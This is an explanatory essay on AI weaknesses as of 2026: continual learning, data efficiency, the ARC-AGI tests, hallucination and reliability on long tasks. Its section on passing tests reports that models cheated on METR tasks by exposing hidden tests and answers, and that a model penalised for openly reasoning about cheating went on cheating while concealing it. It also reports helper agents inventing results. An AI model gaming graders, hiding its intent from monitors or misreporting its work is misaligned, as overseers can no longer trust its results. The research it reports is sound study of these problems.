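**Regular retraining** is how labs now update their models. The new knowledge ends up in all the weights, and replay, which means mixing in some of the old text, protects the old knowledge. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They continued training existing models on hundreds of billions of new tokens with replay, raising the learning rate and then lowering it again. The resulting models, with up to 10 billion parameters, matched models retrained from scratch on all the data. So a lab can add a large body of new text without serious forgetting if it still has the old text.

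The cycle can be short when many users give the same kind of feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it released new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, using data on which suggestions people accepted to train them. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But this wouldn't help the accountant much. Her company may not let a lab train on its records, and even if it did, the lab wouldn't want to teach the $500 rule to every other customer's agent.

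**Updating a small part of the weights** would let each company have its own version of the model. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million entries. LoRA can adjust it by training two tables of 8,192 by 16, with about 262,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. A provider can store each customer's addition as a separate file and load it next to the shared model.

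Training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters. They then used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. This model learned the new facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11%. This is one of the most promising results on forgetting, although the model was small and was taught isolated facts rather than skills.

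**Training during use** goes further and updates the model while it works. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study material about it, and then train on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Reinforcement learning taught the model what sort of study material worked, and testing each piece took 30 to 45 seconds. The model still showed catastrophic forgetting, doing worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

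Separate weights also make a model more expensive to run, because a lab normally processes many customers' requests together using one copy. A lab would have to keep checking a model that changes every day. Epoch AI points out that a model able to learn on the job could gain dangerous capabilities it lacked when the lab tested it before release.

### Networks designed to keep learning

**Fast and slow memory** divides the work within the network. Most weights stay fixed, while a small memory changes with every piece of text. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google, the memory $M$ changes roughly as follows, leaving out a momentum term:

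$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} - \eta_t\nabla \ell_t$$

The error $\ell_t$ measures how badly the memory predicted the new information, so surprising text changes the memory more. The rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of each change, and $\alpha_t$ sets how quickly old content fades. The accountant's correction on Monday should be surprising, and the later claims that followed the rule much less so. The memory has a fixed size, so reading from it takes no more computation when the text is longer. Titans handled contexts of over 2 million tokens and beat GPT-4, a far larger model, on a test of combining facts scattered through long documents.

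The researchers then extended the idea in a design called Hope, which has several memories that change at different speeds. An employee needs something similar, with one memory for today's claims and another for habits that form over months. But these experiments used small models and mostly measured language and recall, not whether a model gets better at a job. The harness would also have to save each user's memory when the session ended for it to help on Friday.

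Dohare and colleagues proposed **continual backpropagation** to address loss of plasticity. The method trains all the weights as usual, but also keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. At each step, it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random starting values. A reset unit has no influence on the output at first, so the reset does little immediate harm, and the method does not replace that unit again for a while. This adds little computation. With this method, the network kept learning new image tasks well throughout the series.

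However, that experiment did not retest the network on earlier tasks, so it measured learning but not retention. Resetting rarely used units could even make forgetting worse, because a unit that matters only for the company's annual audit would look useless for most of the year and could be reset.

### Disagreement over how much it matters

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argues that this weakness limits how much economic value AI can create. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why people are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they do in each laboratory. He says most jobs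 involve a hundred such tasks a day.

He also sees evidence in the labs' spending on training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He says most of this spending would be pointless if the labs expected models to learn on the job soon. This argument is weaker than his first, because a lab that expects continual learning in three years still has to sell a product this year, and it is cheaper to teach a skill once if every customer wants it.

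Some lab staff doubt that the weakness will matter much. Amodei told Patel in a February 2026 interview that continual learning might not be a barrier at all, because models might generalise well enough from their training and learn the rest in context. A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that labs could update models every month, then every week, and that agents trained in enough varied environments could learn to work out new situations as they go, using notes. Thousands of copies could also pool their experience. Even if AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies could collect it ten times as fast as one person could collect theirs. The reader concedes that this fails for skills such as winning a war, where nobody can run a thousand trials. Within the labs, though, Dubois and Hassabis both count continual learning among the major unsolved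 problems.

Later events support both sides. Patel wrote that the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn, because the models were nowhere near as capable. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of more than $100 billion, about 1/300 of knowledge workers' earnings if those total $30 trillion a year. So labs can earn far more from models than they did in 2025 without the models learning as employees do, though this revenue is still tiny compared with wages. Patel also predicted that labs would make real but partial progress in 2026 and might need another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level, and the EBR-bench results so far fit that prediction.

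Those results suggest that notes will be enough for short periods, but it is much less clear whether notes can replace years of experience. Epoch AI also ran some models for 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped these longer runs in September because the extra practice had little effect. Models released since then may benefit more, but nobody has yet tested them on anything like six months in one job.

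Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the labs are neglecting a solvable problem. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If they are right, releasing models more often will always leave them somewhat out of date and without most of the knowledge specific to any one office.

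There is little published evidence for a fix, because the main experiments concern plasticity in networks far smaller than today's language models. Lin and colleagues' result is more directly relevant to forgetting. A convincing test would be to train a large model on one company's corrections for several months, then check that it still followed the early ones and had not become worse at anything else.

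## Learning from little data and generalising to new situations

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. It matters for an office agent because saving every correction would help much less if the agent needed a thousand corrections to learn what an employee learns from one. During training, language models have far lower sample efficiency than people. But by late 2026 the best models, once trained, could work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than most people.

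### A hundred million words

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 14. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many as the child heard. For any model trained on tens of trillions of tokens, the ratio is about 100,000 or more.

The ratio leaves out what a child starts with. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network's weights start as random numbers. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, and much of that has little to do with the brain. The genome therefore has room for a good way of learning, but not for much knowledge of the world.

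Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest models. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, so sight can't explain most of why children need so many fewer words than models to learn language.

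More importantly, language models learn about far more subjects than a child does. One model can write Python, explain contract law and translate Finnish, which a typical 14-year-old can't. The 2023 winners of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, scored higher on the organisers' language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn grammar, and much of the extra text goes towards knowledge that children don't have.

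AI still needs far more data than people do to learn some individual skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of robots. A person can learn to operate one by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. To teach a robot to do the same work by itself, companies have to collect examples of people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes.

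### Getting more from the same text

Labs are running short of new text, which gives them a reason to improve sample efficiency. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how good a model can get from 200 million tokens with no limit on computing power. With the usual settings, repeating the text helped at first, but then the models overfitted, memorising their training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

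Stronger weight decay did solve it. At each training step, weight decay multiplies every weight by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the customary strength of 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.01% a step. The best strength for the largest models was 3.2, which shrinks each weight by 0.32%. A weight that records an accident of one document then fades before that document comes round again, while training keeps renewing a weight that helps with thousands of documents. With the stronger decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

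Ensembles went below that limit. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 0.5, but one gives 0.4 to a second word and 0.1 to a third, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the correct word to 0.56, because the two models make different mistakes. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

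The best combination of these methods would match the usual recipe with 5.17 times less text. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, so the researchers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger system's probabilities. A single model distilled from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Training five models that each read the text 16 times takes 80 times as much computation as training one model of the same size that reads it once. *q0* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation, which builds the ensemble from snapshots of a single training run.

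Another way to reuse text is to have a model rewrite it. When Moonshot was developing Kimi K2, it tested how well a model learned facts from encyclopaedia text. After ten passes over the original, the model answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. This gain comes from a full-sized frontier project, so it is more likely than most to hold at scale. But the model that does the rewriting has usually been trained on trillions of words, so the method doesn't show that a network can learn from little data.

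Some researchers change the training task instead. In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the exercise is the same on every pass through the text. A diffusion language model learns to predict a random selection of hidden tokens from the rest, so the exercise changes with each pass. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni and colleagues found that such models overtook ordinary ones when both were trained on a limited text many times. Gao and colleagues then got similar gains by adding noise and stronger weight decay to ordinary training. The benefit may therefore come mostly from making memorisation harder, regardless of the prediction task.

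Nobody has published evidence that the fivefold gain persists at the size of a frontier model. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 12,000 times as many. The paper also reports that the best recipe can need too many sequential training steps to be practical. Training on 36 trillion tokens 16 times, in batches of half a million tokens, would take over a billion steps. At one step a second, that is 36 years, and extra chips can't begin a step before the previous one has finished. Larger batches would shorten the run but might lose some of the gain.

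The methods look more useful for specialised subjects. Starting from a pretrained model, Kim and colleagues got better results with 4 billion tokens of mathematical text than the usual method got with 73 billion. A lab could do the same for a field with little text.

Even if the fivefold gain held everywhere, it would only reduce the ratio from 270,000 to about 50,000. That would still be valuable to a lab. If its need for text doubled every year, the lab would gain a little over two years.

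Much larger reductions in training data are possible on narrow problems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch on about 1,000 visual puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the network outscored many language models trained on trillions of words. But every concept in the test puzzles also appeared in the training puzzles. On a harder set, the score fell to 7%.

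### Two students

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that models' need for so much data is part of a deeper weakness, that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that pass very hard tests still make silly mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

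Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, because that student has something beyond practice. He thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, since labs collect every contest problem and then generate new ones. He also suspects that researchers draw on benchmarks when choosing what to train on, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

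The labs' spending fits this description. Patel's essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says labs have paid experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers for the exact abilities that benchmarks test. Millidge likens this to the old expert systems, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge rule by rule.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. His argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a programmer may be reusing much older abilities, such as language and planning.

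The comparison also leaves out what the second student had learned from years of school and ordinary life before those 100 hours. A trained model can likewise draw on everything it learned earlier when it meets a new problem, so it could learn slowly during training but quickly from its context afterwards. Sutskever's case is strongest for learning during training. Testing how well a model learns from its context requires problems that nobody could have practised.

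### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how much it already knows. There have been three so far.

| Test | Introduced | What the test-taker does | Early AI score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 20% in 2020 | 98.5% |
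| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules combined | 24% in the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% in March 2026 | 100% |

A person takes about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first test and 5 minutes in the second. Base models of every size did badly on the first test, and scores rose only when models began to reason before answering. Progress on the second test was quick. As late as December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, listed 37.6% as the best result from a commercial model, at a cost of $2.20 a puzzle.

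*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the interactive test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To avoid testing acquired knowledge, the designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made these to differ from the public ones.

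The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. Here $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ the median number among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more.

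The designers' statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. The designers dropped games that didn't meet this threshold. An unfinished level counts as zero, so a typical person would score well below 100%.

For four months, models scored no higher than 7.8%, a record GPT-5.6 Sol set in early July. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. According to ARC Prize, Astra's run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it, so Astra cost about 20 times as much. At its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using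 fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Astra's September result relied on a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher scores seem fairer for comparing models with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move.

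These results contradict the strongest reading of Sutskever's claim. A model can now work out the rules of a game it has never seen with less trial and error than a typical person. Mathematics provides further evidence against his analogy, which implies that models, like a student who only practised for contests, should do poorly in research. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

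But the test counts only actions, so the model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. The games are also small and predictable, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's score does not prove general intelligence.

The six months between the first and last scores also partly support Sutskever's view. People solved these games the first time they saw them, while models that could already do advanced mathematics scored below 1%. Labs then had half a year to prepare for the format. Some of that failure, however, came from models losing their work rather than being unable to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the software retained its reasoning and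 compacted long conversations. It then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

### Uneven ability

On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3 it scores 2.6%, while Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap, but the two tests also require different skills. ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles show all the evidence at once, whereas ARC-AGI-3 uses games in which the player has to find the evidence by trying things.

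A single weak skill can ruin an otherwise good performance. Suppose a game requires a player to explore, understand the rules, find the goal and plan a route. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the game 81% of the time. If its success rate at exploring falls to 30% and the other rates stay the same, it completes only 26% of games. Fixing one weakness can therefore raise a model's score sharply, and a model can perform very differently on two tasks that look alike to a person if only one depends on the weak skill.

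Models also practise some kinds of task more densely than others. A lab can have a model invent puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, almost any test puzzle will resemble one the model has practised. The test's designers think this happened, whether or not the labs intended it. One sign they found was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test.

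Comparing a model's gain on a famous test with its gain on a similar one that labs have not targeted can help distinguish general skill from narrow practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record but only tied with two other models on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

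Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 probably gained some general skill and more skill specific to the ARC-AGI-3 format. Game-by-game results from several unfamiliar tests would give a better estimate of both gains.

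Very different results on similar tasks are another sign of narrow preparation. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because the researchers had in effect solved only the first kind of game for the model.

Astra's near-perfect score across 55 private games is much harder to explain this way. More general preparation could still have helped, such as learning to test one guess at a time and write down the result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent that works like this from an open model. It tries a few actions, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Without any training on the test games, it scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard,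 where no smaller open model on ARC Prize's main list had come close. This method should be useful in many unfamiliar situations, so it would count as a fairly general skill even if labs taught it to their models with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as discovering hidden rules. The first scores will be the most informative about generalisation, because labs will not yet have had time to practise the format.

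## Errors in reasoning, reliability and judgement

By late 2026, models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. But they still confidently made false statements, often failed on long tasks, exploited flaws in the tests used to grade them, and chose poor research directions. These weaknesses do little harm in formal mathematics, because a computer rejects every false step. The recent proofs are therefore strong evidence that models can reason well, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable elsewhere.

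### What two proofs settled

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof he found with Claude as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

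A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the intended one. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

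Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With the method taught in school, the work of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^3$, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by 8. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2 in the end. At 9/4, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by $2^{9/4}$, or about 4.8. Proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4 requires showing that one algorithm can reach it and that no other algorithm can beat it, including those nobody has thought of.

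Models have improved at hard mathematics more generally, beyond these most famous results. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher.

One older claim was that language models can only rearrange text they have seen. Neither proof existed for a model to copy, so the claim is true only if "rearrange" is defined so loosely that it also describes what human mathematicians do.

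LeCun argued that if each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the path to a correct answer, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. If each line of a proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, and a model can rewrite a line that Lean rejects.

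The third claim came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models also reasoned for less time as they neared that size, and giving them the solution method hardly helped. Many readers concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

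Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied that some of the larger puzzles in another family had no solution, and that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the 64,000-token limit. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at around 10 tokens a move. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves, they could do it.

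The length limit can't explain every failure, since models were already failing at 10 disks, which take only 1,023 moves. But a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 1,023 of them without an error only 36% of the time. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake by giving each move to a separate model call and having several calls vote on it. Apple's experiment is therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to reason, and the proofs of 2026 rule out the broader conclusion.

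### Confident false statements

When a model answers in ordinary language, there is no proof checker like Lean to catch its errors. In publishing case studies of scientists working with GPT-5, OpenAI warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows rules, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so its wrong answers are still convincing dates.

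Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays will get about three right and outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time. RL with pass-or-fail scores rewards lucky guesses in the same way.

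OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

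$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. At 75% the penalty is 3 points, and they would score −201 and −56. Both would have done better to say nothing at all.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, deducts a point for each wrong answer in its Omniscience index. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly, more than its rivals. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining, which reduced its net score to 13. A lab can therefore make a model know more without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

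The remedy works only if a model can estimate $p$. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives some reason to think it can, because the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The match became much worse after post-training. So the information seems to be present before post-training, and different scoring might preserve it. For simple facts, a model can also search for the answer.

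Models find it harder to estimate their confidence in a whole piece of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of two research projects by agents, reports that frontier models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task, even though they succeed more often. A lab can automatically check a model's answers about a million birthdays, but it has far fewer week-long projects of known quality, and so much less data for teaching this kind of calibration.

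### Compounding errors on long tasks

As Dubois pointed out, small risks add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of attempts. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If its 50% horizon is $h$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

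$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

A task twice as long as the horizon then has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate. The horizon at an 80% success rate is $h\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32h$.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 4.1 hours |
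| 99% | 1.4% | 23 minutes |

METR's original 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times. Differences between tasks can explain the larger drop. If an agent's 50% horizon is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest, its combined 50% horizon is 3 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes, 4.5 times shorter, because it fails some of the harder tasks even when they are short.

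OpenAI's records of its own agents allow another rough check on whether agents fail at a constant rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. On two- to four-hour tasks, the rate was 46%. If a typical task in the longer group takes twice as long, a constant hourly failure rate predicts a success rate of $0.46^2$, or 21%. The agents did better, perhaps because they corrected some of their mistakes, but researchers may also have given them only long tasks that suited them.

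An agent is much more reliable if it can correct its mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs some of those errors straight away, only the uncorrected ones make the task fail.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 50% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

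If an agent repairs 99% of its errors instead of 90%, its horizon becomes ten times longer, even though it makes errors at the same rate per step. Repairing more errors lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor, so the 80% horizon remains about a third of the 50% one.

Checking the finished work also changes that ratio. If a reliable checker lets an agent start again up to three times, the agent fails only if all four attempts fail. In Ord's model, these retries lengthen a 50% horizon from 27 hours to 72, and an 80% horizon from 8.7 hours to 43, which is 60% of the new 50% horizon. Much of the agents' advantage in programming probably comes from this, since tests often show whether a program works, while a legal opinion can't be checked this way before the client relies on it.

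These calculations treat errors as independent, but one error can cause others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models carry out a long series of simple steps. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. This result is encouraging, but the steps were very simple, and an agent on a real project can also lose track of its instructions.

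Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that worked for six days and found that they recovered from some errors but not others. A main agent delegated work to helpers, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five. Yet both final papers exceeded a page limit that the agents had been given at the start. The researchers suspect that the agents lost track of instructions as the harness repeatedly summarised earlier text. A simple program in the harness can enforce a page limit, but someone has to know in advance which instructions the agent will forget.

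### Passing the test and missing the purpose

A check can help an agent recover from errors only if passing it means the work is good. Otherwise the agent may learn to pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

RL encourages this most on hard problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and seven honest ones fail while the eighth passes by reading the expected answers from an exposed grader file. Group-relative scoring gives the eighth attempt the largest possible advantage, so training makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely. If enough training environments have flaws like this, looking for them becomes a generally useful habit.

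In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

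| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs removes several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% interval then ranges from 13 hours to 11,400 hours.

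Work can also pass a test without cheating and still be of little use. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real changes to open-source software. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of the work was ready for the maintainers to accept, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. The best models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still a gap between their test results and their usefulness. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index.

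Labs can repair flawed graders, keep some tests hidden, and have another model read an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. But training against such a monitor is risky. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, the remaining 10% still earns rewards, so the agent learns the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

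METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on what its reasoning revealed. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it. If the rate of detected cheating falls, models could be behaving better or hiding their cheating better, and tests of the finished model alone can't show which.

### Judgement in research

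Research has more of these problems than most work, because nobody can write a complete test for a discovery that hasn't been made. Epoch AI tried to get round this by asking agents to match a discovery that people had already made. It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method for training a model. Neither had seen the method people had discovered, and each had to invent a better training method than the one it was given, without internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

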